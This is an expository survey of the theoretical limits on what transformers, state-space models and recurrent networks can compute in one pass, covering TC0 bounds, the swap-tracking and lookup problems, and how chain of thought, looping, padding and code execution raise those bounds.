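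Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older design, read tokens one at a time and update a state vector after each, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. This makes them slow to train, because a processor can't start on token 5,000 until it has finished the 4,999 before it. Transformers avoid this wait by processing tokens in parallel during training, which is a large part of why developers can train them on trillions of tokens. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) argue that this parallelism also limits what transformers can compute, and that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

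These limits apply to a model that must answer in a single pass through its layers. If the model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, it gets more passes.

### Circuits, depth and TC0

A circuit is a network of simple gates, wired without loops, that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Since gates at the same level can work at once, depth measures how long the computation takes. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

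A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length n and a size that grows no faster than some power of n. Without the limit on size, a lookup table with 2ⁿ rows could solve any problem in very few steps.

TC0 includes some tasks that look sequential. In long addition, people carry digits from right to left, one column at a time. But in binary, the carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right where the two digits agree. The carry is 1 if both those digits are 1, and 0 if both are 0 or there is no such column. In 0110 + 0011, the nearest agreeing column to the right of the leftmost one contains two 1s, so the leftmost column receives a carry and the sum is 1001. A circuit can do this search for all columns at the same time.

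An attention head can also carry out the search, so a few layers are enough to add numbers of any length, provided the model has the precision to tell positions apart. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), lists multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute, on the grounds that a carry can travel only one position per layer. The shortcut shows that this is wrong. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can even multiply together n numbers of n bits each. The number of layers therefore does not by itself explain why a transformer gets a long sum wrong.

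### Why a transformer's answer lies in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, provided that every value it passes from one step to the next fits in c · log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. Each step must also need no more memory than that.

Logarithmic precision is a compromise between fixed and unlimited precision. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer could not spread its attention evenly over a long enough text. With unlimited precision, it could store unlimited memory in the digits of one number, and earlier theorists had shown that such a transformer could run any program. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20 bits, which is enough to identify any position in the text, but a constant multiple of that is too little to store a long text in full.

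The proof replaces each layer with a piece of circuit. A function of c · log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a lookup table of polynomial size can compute it, and a circuit can read such a table in depth 3. One layer then works as follows:

- Tables compute the attention score for every pair of positions, all at once.
- A threshold circuit adds up the n scores for each position. Call its depth s, which does not depend on n.
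- More tables divide each score by the total and multiply the result by the vector at the earlier position.
- A second adding circuit, again of depth s, sums these weighted vectors.
- A last set of tables applies the feed-forward step.

Each layer needs depth 9 + 2s, and converting the tokens into vectors needs another 3. A transformer with d layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, a formula that does not include n. For 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200s.

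This version of the argument allows the circuits for different lengths to be unrelated, and a family of unrelated circuits can have answers built into it that no program could work out. Merrill and Sabharwal closed this gap by showing that a single program, using memory proportional to log n, can print the right circuit for any length. Complexity theorists call such a family uniform. Uniformity suits transformers because they apply the same weights to every text.

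Uniformity also makes the result comparable with ordinary classes of problems, such as P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some power of n. Unless P and uniform TC0 are equal, no transformer of this kind can, in one pass, solve every system of linear equations exactly or decide for every set of if-then rules whether it is consistent. The result gives only an upper limit, so a problem in TC0 may still be beyond a particular transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal mention that the restriction might help learning by leaving fewer functions to choose between, but they had no evidence for this.

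### Tracking five objects through a series of swaps

Five balls, A to E, sit in slots 1 to 5. Swapping the contents of slots 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4 changes the row from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so ball A ends in slot 5. The general version of this problem has n swaps instead of three.

A person can do this with almost no memory, since five balls have only 120 possible orders. An RNN can do it with one layer, by storing the current order in its state and updating it after each swap. Both methods take n steps for n swaps, but a parallel method takes fewer. Any two neighbouring swaps can be combined into a single rearrangement, and so can any two neighbouring rearrangements, so 1,024 swaps become 512 rearrangements, then 256, and finally one after ten rounds. The number of rounds is log₂ n, which grows slowly but without limit as n increases.

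That places the problem in NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. NC1 contains everything in TC0. To show that the swap problem is also in TC0, someone would have to find a method whose number of rounds doesn't grow with n.

Other tracking problems have such a method. You can tell whether a light is on after n presses of its switch by counting the presses, and threshold gates can count in a fixed number of rounds. This task, called parity, can still be hard for a transformer to learn. Counting doesn't work for the balls because the order of the swaps matters. Starting from ABC, swapping slots 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB.

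Order matters with four balls too, yet that problem is in TC0. David Barrington showed in 1989 why five is different. Suppose we perform one rearrangement, a, then another, b, then undo a, then undo b. If either a or b leaves every ball in place, so does the whole sequence. If both move balls and their order matters, the sequence moves some balls too. It therefore works like an AND gate, with movement standing for 1. A large formula needs many levels of these gates, with the outputs of each level serving as inputs to the next. With four balls, three levels of nesting always return every ball to its starting place, so the result no longer depends on the inputs. With five, suitable choices of a and b preserve that dependence through any number of levels.

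Barrington could therefore translate every problem in NC1 into a series of rearrangements of five objects, whose length is polynomial in the input size. A TC0 method for these rearrangements would then solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 ≠ NC1, but nobody had proved it by August 2026. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) points out that nobody had proved that even one problem in P lies outside TC0. If the conjecture is false, the theorem about transformers still holds, but it no longer rules out tracking the swaps. The question may not stay open for long. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about circuits that add and multiply, which had served as a warm-up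 for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result does not settle whether TC0 ≠ NC1.

The same swaps appear in more familiar tasks. A story in which Alice and Carl trade coins, then Carl and Emma, is the same problem, and so is a program that exchanges entries in a list. Merrill and colleagues also built it into chess, with a 12-move sequence that exchanges two black pieces while White moves one piece back and forth. How a task is written can change how hard it is. Their chess proof applies only when moves are written as a starting square and a target square, and the task may be easier in the usual notation, which also names the piece.

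### State-space models share the limit

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so developers have tried other designs. State-space models, the best known of which are S4 and Mamba, keep a running state as an RNN does. Some large models mix state-space layers with attention layers. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the alternatives, describes one called Jamba, which uses Mamba layers.

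A state-space layer updates its state h after each input x by the rule hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ, where A and B are matrices. Because the update is linear, the layer can compute the state at any point directly as a sum of earlier inputs, each multiplied by a product of the A matrices in between. This makes these models fast to train but also limits them. In S4, A is the same at every step, so the product is a power of A. In Mamba, A changes with the input but is always diagonal, so the product reduces to multiplying numbers, and their order doesn't matter. Merrill and colleagues showed that threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute both kinds of product, which puts S4 and Mamba in TC0 alongside transformers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba*, reached the same conclusion even for numbers with polynomially many bits. A fixed stack that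 mixes Mamba and attention layers is also in TC0, since each of its layers is.

A modest change of design removes the limit. If each input has its own full matrix, the matrix for a swap can exchange two entries of the state, and one layer can track the balls perfectly. Merrill and colleagues tested such a model, along with an RNN, a transformer, S4 and Mamba, on three tasks. Each task had 60 possible states, so the tasks differed only in how the updates combine. In the hardest, the states were 60 of the 120 orders of five objects. In the second, the order of the updates matters, but TC0 circuits can solve the task. The third was addition modulo 60, where the order of the updates doesn't matter.

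The RNN and the modified state-space model needed one layer at every sequence length. On the hardest task, the transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to stay above 90% accuracy as sequences got longer, as the theory predicts. They also needed more layers on the second task, although in theory a fixed number would be enough if they could express everything in TC0. Either these architectures can express only part of TC0, or suitable weights exist but training didn't find them. Extra layers may have helped on the hardest task for the same reason, so the results are consistent with the theorem but don't isolate its effect.

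The proof doesn't cover every recent design. Fichtl and colleagues also describe Kimi Linear, in which three of every four layers use an update rule with matrices that depend on the input and are not diagonal.

### Looking up one fact through another

A different line of argument needs no unproved conjecture. It counts how much information attention can carry between parts of a text.

Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people, and then lists the mother of each of those mothers. The question is who John's maternal grandmother is. Answering it means applying one function, g, to John and another, f, to the result. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't do this reliably for every pair of lists if

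H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of values each head outputs and p is the number of bits in each value.

The proof turns the layer into a game for three people. Grace has the list g, Faye has the list f, and Xavier has the question and is the only one who receives messages. Each head's output at the question is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights, and both sums split into parts from Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens. For Xavier to compute the layer's output, Faye needs to send only her part of the two sums, which is d + 1 numbers for each head, or H(d + 1)p bits in all.

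Grace can tell Xavier who John's mother is. Faye doesn't know this, so her message has to work for every possible mother. There are nⁿ possible lists f, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If her message is shorter, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will answer some question wrong for one of them.

Peng and colleagues also showed that the layer gets at least a fraction R / (3n log₂ n) of cases wrong, averaged over random lists and questions, where R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p is the number of missing bits. GPT-3's attention layers have 96 heads with 128 values each. At 16 bits per value, H(d + 1)p is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits.

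| People in each list | Bits needed (n log₂ n) | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 132,877 | none |
| 20,000 | 285,754 | at least 10% |
| 100,000 | 1,660,964 | at least 29% |

The guarantee applies only to one layer, and it starts at about 14,350 people, which requires a very long prompt. Peng and colleagues presented the theorem as a possible root cause of hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. In their opening example, a model failed to give the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father even though the prompt contained both facts it needed. Two facts are thousands of times too few for the inequality to hold, so that mistake must have had another cause.

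A second layer mostly removes the problem. The first layer finds John's mother, and the second looks her up in the other list. *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms* (Ye, 2026) describes weights that do such a lookup by giving the matching entry an attention score at least (ln n)² higher than any other, where n is the number of entries. For 1,000 entries, the margin is about 48. Because the attention formula exponentiates the scores, all the other entries together receive less than 10⁻¹⁷ of the attention.

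Longer chains of lookups need more layers. In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved the first unconditional bound for transformers with several layers. Their task is a chain of L lookups, in which each result, sometimes together with part of the question, determines where to look next. In Ye's account, a transformer with L layers can do this only if its size, measured by H × d × p, grows as a power of n, while one with L + 1 layers can do it with a size that grows as a power of log n.

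The proof again treats parts of the text as people who exchange messages, with one round for each layer. The question comes last in the text and each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the messages from the parts that hold the later lookups can't depend on the question. Chen, Peng and Wu showed that if the messages are small, a large set of different lists produces identical messages in every round. The model must then give the same answer for all of these lists, although their right answers differ.

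This shows that having one layer too few can require an enormous amount of width. It doesn't prove TC0 ≠ NC1, because a chain of fixed length L is easy for threshold circuits, which may have any polynomial size.

Designs with a running state have the opposite weakness, since they can be good at tracking changes but have trouble finding things. Ye gives a bound for linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size. To look up a single entry in a list of n, a model with L such layers, H heads per layer, d values per head and p bits per value needs L × H × d(d + 1) × p to be at least n log₂ n. One ordinary attention layer can manage with far less. With 48 layers, 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16-bit numbers, the left side is about 406 million bits, which meets this requirement for lists of up to about 17 million entries.

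### What the bounds mean for real models

These theorems all concern inputs that grow without limit while the model stays the same or grows slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small. For the swaps, we can work out how small n needs to be.

Suppose each position in the first layer combines its own swap with the one just before it. In the second layer, each position combines its result with the result from two positions back, in the third with the result from four positions back, and so on. After ℓ layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^ℓ swaps, so twenty layers cover 1,048,576 swaps. Each layer needs only one head that attends a fixed distance back and a feed-forward network that can combine any two of the 120 orders, which is a table of 14,400 entries.

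So a model with dozens of layers could in principle track five objects through any text that fits in its context window. If it loses track after 30 swaps, training may not have found suitable weights, or the model may be using its layers for something else. The TC0 bound does not explain this failure, and more or better training could fix it without changing the design.

Depth therefore helps a lot with this kind of problem, since each added layer doubles the length a model can handle. Width usually helps much less. A circuit in TC0 may already have any polynomial size, so widening a model, even in proportion to the length of the text, doesn't take it out of TC0. In the grandmother problem, doubling the number of heads raises the point where failure is certain from about 14,350 people to about 26,900, whereas adding a second layer makes possible a method that works for far longer lists. Yuan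 and colleagues compare width to the capacity of each message and depth to the number of rounds of messages. In a long enough chain, more capacity can't make up for missing rounds.

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared depth and width by training 54 transformers from scratch on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The models came in three sizes and three shapes (deep, wide and balanced), with three kinds of training data and two ways of encoding position. On puzzles that involve a lot of backtracking, doubling the width at a fixed depth changed the best accuracy by less than one percentage point.

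The benefit of depth depended on how the models encoded position. Some used absolute encoding, which gives each position in the text its own vector. Among these, the deep models beat the wide ones in all 18 comparisons at the two larger sizes, by up to 11.25 points. The others used rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, and the gap between deep and wide models was less than one point. Switching one large, wide model from absolute to rotary encoding raised its accuracy from 42% to 54% with no change in depth.

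These results support the claim that width alone does little, but they are weak evidence for a depth limit. If the wide models had failed only because they had too few rounds of computation, a better position encoding should not have let them catch up. The models also wrote out their search as they went, so their number of sequential steps was not fixed. Zhang and colleagues draw an accuracy ceiling based on TC0, but they fitted it to the same 54 models and assumed that the number of layers limits the depth of search a model can follow.

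Scores on hard mathematics tests are no better as evidence. Yuan and colleagues cite Gemini 3 Pro's 23.44% on a set of competition problems and GPT-5.2 Pro's 29.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath as signs that discrete reasoning is difficult for these models. Before the end of the same year, AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP. Models reason at length before answering such problems, so neither the early failures nor the later successes show what a model can compute in one pass.

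### Do undecidable problems set a permanent limit?

Some researchers make the much broader claim that mathematical logic guarantees errors in language models of any size. Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable for this reason. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) builds on that argument and adds limits on storage and data. The core argument has two parts.

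One part uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models of some kind and a list of all possible questions. The "correct" answer to question 0 is then defined as something other than model 0's output, the answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, and so on.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
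|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| "Correct" answer | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong, including every later version of a model during training, since these are on the list too. Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model can be made to fail on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof contradicts each model only once. This is because it chooses the model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k. Going through the models in the order 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on repairs the proof.

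The other part uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. So any model that always answers yes or no to this question must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, someone could add a table of corrections, and the model plus the table would solve the halting problem. Mohsin and colleagues point out that people ask such questions, for example whether a loop in their code will ever end.

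The theorems are sound, but they are too general to be a good guide to what AI can achieve. Mohsin and colleagues say that the results hold for transformers, RNNs and state-space models, however they are trained. The results also hold for pocket calculators, hand-written expert systems and any future AI. They therefore can't explain why a transformer fails at something another system does well, and they give no reason to expect a new architecture to do better. They also don't show that AI must fall short of human ability, unless human thought does something that no program could, as the physicist Roger Penrose has argued. The TC0 bound is less general, because a single-layer RNN isn't subject to it.

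The diagonal argument is also weaker than it sounds, because its "correct" answers are defined only to disagree with the models on the list and have nothing to do with facts. Those answers follow a computable rule, so a program outside the list could get all of them right. Adding that program to the list would produce a new set of answers, at least one of which it would get wrong.

Neither part puts a bound on how often a model makes mistakes on the questions people ask. Infinitely many failures can still be a tiny share of all cases, just as there are infinitely many powers of two but they are rare among large numbers. Turing's theorem rules out only a method that decides for every program whether it ends, and programmers routinely prove that particular loops end.

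A system can avoid giving any false answers about halting if it is allowed to say that it doesn't know. It could run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if the program stops, answer "no" if it finds a proof that the program runs forever, and otherwise decline to answer. Mohsin and colleagues reasonably count a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, but a system can be incomplete without hallucinating.

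## How written steps, repeated layers and tools raise that bound

Unlike Turing's theorem, which applies to every computer, the TC0 bound applies only to a transformer that answers in one pass through its layers. A model that writes intermediate results and reads them back, a method called chain of thought, makes a new pass for every token, so it can take more sequential steps on a longer problem. Developers can also add sequential computation by running the same layers repeatedly, using a suitable recurrent network, or letting the model run code.

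### One swap per written step

Take the five balls again. They start as ABCDE, and the model writes down the new order after each swap.

| Pass | What the model looks up | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE, swap slots 1 and 3 | CBADE |
| 2 | CBADE, swap slots 3 and 5 | CBEDA |
| 3 | CBEDA, swap slots 2 and 4 | CDEBA |

On every pass, one attention head finds the last order written, another finds the next swap, and a feed-forward network combines them. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so combining them takes a table of 1,200 entries. A model with a few layers can therefore follow any number of swaps, as long as it has room to write and enough precision to tell positions apart.

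Within a single pass, the bottom layer can't use a result from the top layer. If the model writes that result as a token, the token enters the next pass at the bottom, and every layer can process it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

Writing out steps is slow. Following 1,024 swaps this way takes 1,024 passes, one after another, whereas repeatedly combining neighbouring swaps in pairs takes ten layers of a single pass. Written tokens also carry little information. A token chosen from 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the model's internal vector at the same position may hold thousands of numbers.

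### How many steps a problem needs

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length n, a model can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve with memory proportional to log n. Li and colleagues tightened the limit to TC0, so a chain this short adds almost nothing to what the model can solve.

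Their argument can be illustrated with an input of a million tokens, for which log₂ n is about 20. If each of 20 steps writes one of two symbols, there are 2²⁰ possible chains, or about a million. A circuit can examine all of them at once and pick the one in which every symbol is what the model would have written. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number is still a power of n, so the circuit keeps a polynomial size and a fixed depth.

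A transformer that writes out a number of steps proportional to n can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once. An automaton with 120 states can solve the ball problem, so a transformer can solve it with these written steps, which it could not do in a single pass if TC0 and NC1 differ.

Transformers that write polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this by simulating a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and which way it moved. To read part of the tape, the transformer attends to the most recent token that recorded a change there. The proof uses idealised attention and a small change to how each layer normalises its input.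 It shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, even if the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits. Each step computes one gate. The encoding of each position stores the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs, so the model looks up two bits, combines them and writes the result. Because the position encodings store the circuit, inputs of different lengths may need different weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights at every length, which is closer to how people use real models.

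Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Even shallow models did well when they wrote out partial results, but without these written steps accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing one number out of five. Other models had to predict the same partial results during training but could not read their own predictions back. They had just as much information about the task but did much worse, so the extra sequential computation mattered, in addition to any help that intermediate steps give to learning.

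### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it answers, so it can use more depth on a longer input without needing more weights. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that for an input of length n, about log n loops are enough to simulate any finite automaton and to decide whether a network of one-way links contains a path between two points. A logarithmic number of written steps can do neither, unless complexity classes that theorists believe to be distinct are the same. Each loop passes on the vectors at every position, whereas a written step passes on a single token.

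The path problem shows how loops help. Suppose the model has already computed, for every pair of points, whether a path of at most four links joins them. A path of at most eight links joins i to j if there is a midpoint k with a path of at most four links from i to k and another from k to j. Each round doubles the length covered, so 128 points take seven rounds.

The same constructions also show how long an input a model of fixed depth can handle. An ordinary transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can simulate any given automaton on n symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. So 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which match the formula only without the rounding.

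For paths, the corresponding limits are 128 points with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with 80. But the method also needs n³ blank tokens for n points, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. That is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. With this method, an 80-layer model would reach its context limit at far fewer points than its depth allows.

Merrill and Sabharwal then trained ordinary transformers to combine even rearrangements of five objects without writing anything down. They used 100 million sequences and recorded the longest input on which the best run stayed at least 95% accurate. Their fitted lines were:

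- layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, at a width of 512
- n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, at a depth of 6 layers, where w is the width

By these fits, going from 6 to 24 layers extends the reliable length from about 23 steps to about 310. Doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 adds only seven steps, and reaching 310 with six layers would take a width above 10¹⁴. That last figure extrapolates far beyond the widths tested, but within the tested range, adding depth clearly helps much more than adding width. The trained models use depth nearly as efficiently as the solution in the proof, so for this task the theory also predicts what models learn.

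### Blank tokens add room but not time

Developers can also append blank tokens to a prompt to give the model more positions to compute in. The model processes these tokens in parallel, so they add no sequential steps. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models told to write only a row of dots, which carry no intermediate results into the next pass, did no better than models that answered immediately.

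Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers padded with polynomially many blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Researchers already knew that these models could solve only problems in TC0, but not that they could solve all of them. The proof assigns one blank to each combination of k input positions, which takes nᵏ blanks for an input of length n. The model can then test a statement such as "some pair of positions holds matching symbols" for every pair at once.

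Padding becomes more powerful if the model also loops. With (log n)ᵈ loops, the model can solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of that depth can solve. Taking all values of d together gives NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends these findings to several types of attention and model width. But it also shows that a fixed-depth padded model drops to AC0 if its numbers have a constant number of bits. AC0 circuits have no counting gates and can't even compute parity.

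| Method | What it can solve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| About log n written steps | Nothing outside TC0 | A few extra passes |
| About n written steps | Every finite automaton, among other problems | n passes in sequence |
| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly P | A very long sequence of passes |
| Polynomial padding | Exactly TC0 | A much longer input |
| About log n loops | Every finite automaton, and paths if padded | More computation per token |
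| Polynomial padding with (log n)ᵈ loops, for any d | Exactly NC | Both a longer input and more computation per token |

Unless NC and P are the same, looping and padding on this scale cannot solve some problems in P. These include deciding whether a set of linear equations has a solution with no negative numbers, and whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. Merrill and Sabharwal report that practical attempts at padding have had mixed results.

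### Looped models at the largest scale tried

According to the theorems, looping raises the bound only if the number of loops grows with the length of the input. The largest looped language models run their shared layers twice, so a single pass is still in TC0. Two loops could still improve predictions at the same cost, and most 2026 experiments test whether they do.

Looping one block four times takes less storage than running four different blocks, but just as much computation. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models with the same total depth and found that r loops lower the loss about as much as r^0.46 separate blocks would. For example, four loops lower it about as much as 1.9 separate blocks. A model with 410 million weights, looped four times, matched an unlooped one with 580 million but took as much computation to train as one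 with a billion.

The exponent depends on the design. Adding parallel channels between loops raised it to 0.65, and a common shortcut that trains only the last few loops lowered it to 0.38. In a test that used about 20 times as much computation as the largest original run, the looped model still trailed.

Repeating layers may help reasoning more than a model's loss indicates. *Looped Transformers*, a survey (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), discusses a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems against 29.3, although it predicted text less well. Other ways of looping to 24 layers scored lower. Eight layers run three times scored 0.9 points below the model with 24 separate layers, six run four times scored 0.5 above it, and four run six times scored 4.5 below it.

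More loops at answer time bring diminishing returns on some tests. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights, was tested on HellaSwag, which involves choosing sensible endings for short passages. It scored 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32, while its speed fell from 726 tokens a second to 380 and then 201. Picking an ending takes few sequential steps, so this plateau is weak evidence about problems that need many. In another study that Le and colleagues cite, a model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 lookups solved some longer chains when given more loops.

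*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, is the largest comparison of looped and ordinary models with matched computation. It tests mixture-of-experts models with up to 54 billion weights outside the token embeddings, though the largest uses only about 1.6 billion weights for each token. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice. To keep computation equal, the researchers made the layers narrower, then added experts to restore the number of weights. The looped models had a lower loss at every size, and the fitted scaling laws imply that they need 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation to reach the same loss.

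The results of Schwethelm and colleagues and of *SMELT* are compatible, because the looped models had fewer weights than the models they were compared with in the first study and about the same number in the second. Weights store facts, and reusing a layer adds no storage. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fits this explanation. With equal training computation, a model with 1.3 billion weights and four or five loops matched one with 2.9 billion on two reasoning benchmarks but scored lower overall.

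Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, compared a looped model of 20 billion weights with an ordinary one of 30 billion. The looped model overtook the ordinary one after about 600 billion of the 800 billion training tokens. The two models took equal time per training step, but the looped one did about 1.4 times as much arithmetic, because it needed less memory and so the hardware ran more efficiently. The result is therefore stronger evidence that looping makes good use of existing hardware than that it gets more out of each operation. They also found that the second loop helped most, so they stopped at two.

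Developers have used the same design for code. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of a model with 40 billion weights that always runs its shared blocks twice.

### Recurrent networks that can follow swaps

State-space models with diagonal matrices can't follow the balls in a fixed number of layers unless TC0 equals NC1, but some newer recurrent designs can. One family builds on DeltaNet, which, according to Fichtl and colleagues, stores a value for each key and corrects that value when the key comes up again. At each token, DeltaNet multiplies its state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is normally between 0 and 1. At β = 1, this erases whatever the state holds in the direction k.

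Riccardo Grazzi, Julien Siems and colleagues showed in 2024 that allowing β to go up to 2 lets such layers track state. At β = 2 the matrix is a reflection. If the first entry of k is 1/√2, the third is −1/√2 and the rest are zero, the matrix swaps entries 1 and 3 of the state and leaves the others unchanged. One layer can therefore follow the balls through any number of swaps. Rearranging five objects can take four swaps, so a layer that receives whole rearrangements needs up to four reflections per token.

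Such a layer can still be trained in parallel, because a computer can combine neighbouring matrices in pairs, just as it can combine swaps. These networks are still weak at finding one entry in a long list, so designs such as Kimi Linear keep some ordinary attention layers.

### The price of long written reasoning

Some problems need very long chains of written steps, because attention can do a lot of work in one step but not an unlimited amount. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that an ordinary computer can simulate t written steps on an input of length n in time of roughly t² + n². So a problem for which every algorithm takes time n⁴ needs about n² written steps, or a million for an input of 1,000 tokens.

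Transformers can also need many written steps for problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, such as parity, which is computable by TC0 circuits. In 2025, Amiri, Huang, Rofin and Hahn proved that transformers whose attention picks out single positions need a number of written steps proportional to the input length to compute parity.

Mistakes also add up. If each step is right with probability p and nothing corrects mistakes, a chain of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. A 1,000-step chain succeeds 37% of the time at 99.9% per step, and 90% of the time at 99.99%. Yuan and colleagues give a harsher bound, in which an initial error of ε can grow to Lᵏε after k steps, for some L above 1. It describes small numerical errors that pass from one step to the next, as they might in a looped model. Writing a token removes such errors whenever the right token is still the most probable one. Models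 can also check their work, so pⁿ applies only to a model that never does.

Real models also have a fixed context window, whereas the theorem about P assumes that the model can read everything it has written. Attention also takes a lot of computation on long texts. This hardly matters for the balls, because the model needs only their latest order, and a harness (the software around the model) could delete the rest. But a search through many possibilities has to keep much more of what the model has written.

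### Moving the computation into a program

A model with a code interpreter can write a program to do a long calculation instead of carrying it out itself. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A program that produces these moves needs just a few lines. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. An interpreter can follow these instructions without a mistake.

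When a network can run code, the bound on a single pass still applies to it, but it only has to write the program and read the result. The interpreter supplies the loops and the exact memory. This works for problems that the model can state precisely, and a wrong program will still give wrong answers. The program can also run out of time or memory, and undecidable problems remain undecidable. Measuring how well the network can execute a procedure by itself therefore requires a test that forbids code, since a test that allows code measures the whole system.

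### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known empirical challenge to written reasoning is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper Apple released in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty: the Tower of Hanoi, a checker-jumping puzzle, a river crossing, and a task of rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move and could not run code. The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

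On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, while using fewer tokens. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, neither kind of model solved any puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning reliably solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks but never solved the ten-disk version, which takes 1,023 moves. Near the difficulty at which they began to fail completely, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well within their limit of 64,000 tokens. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

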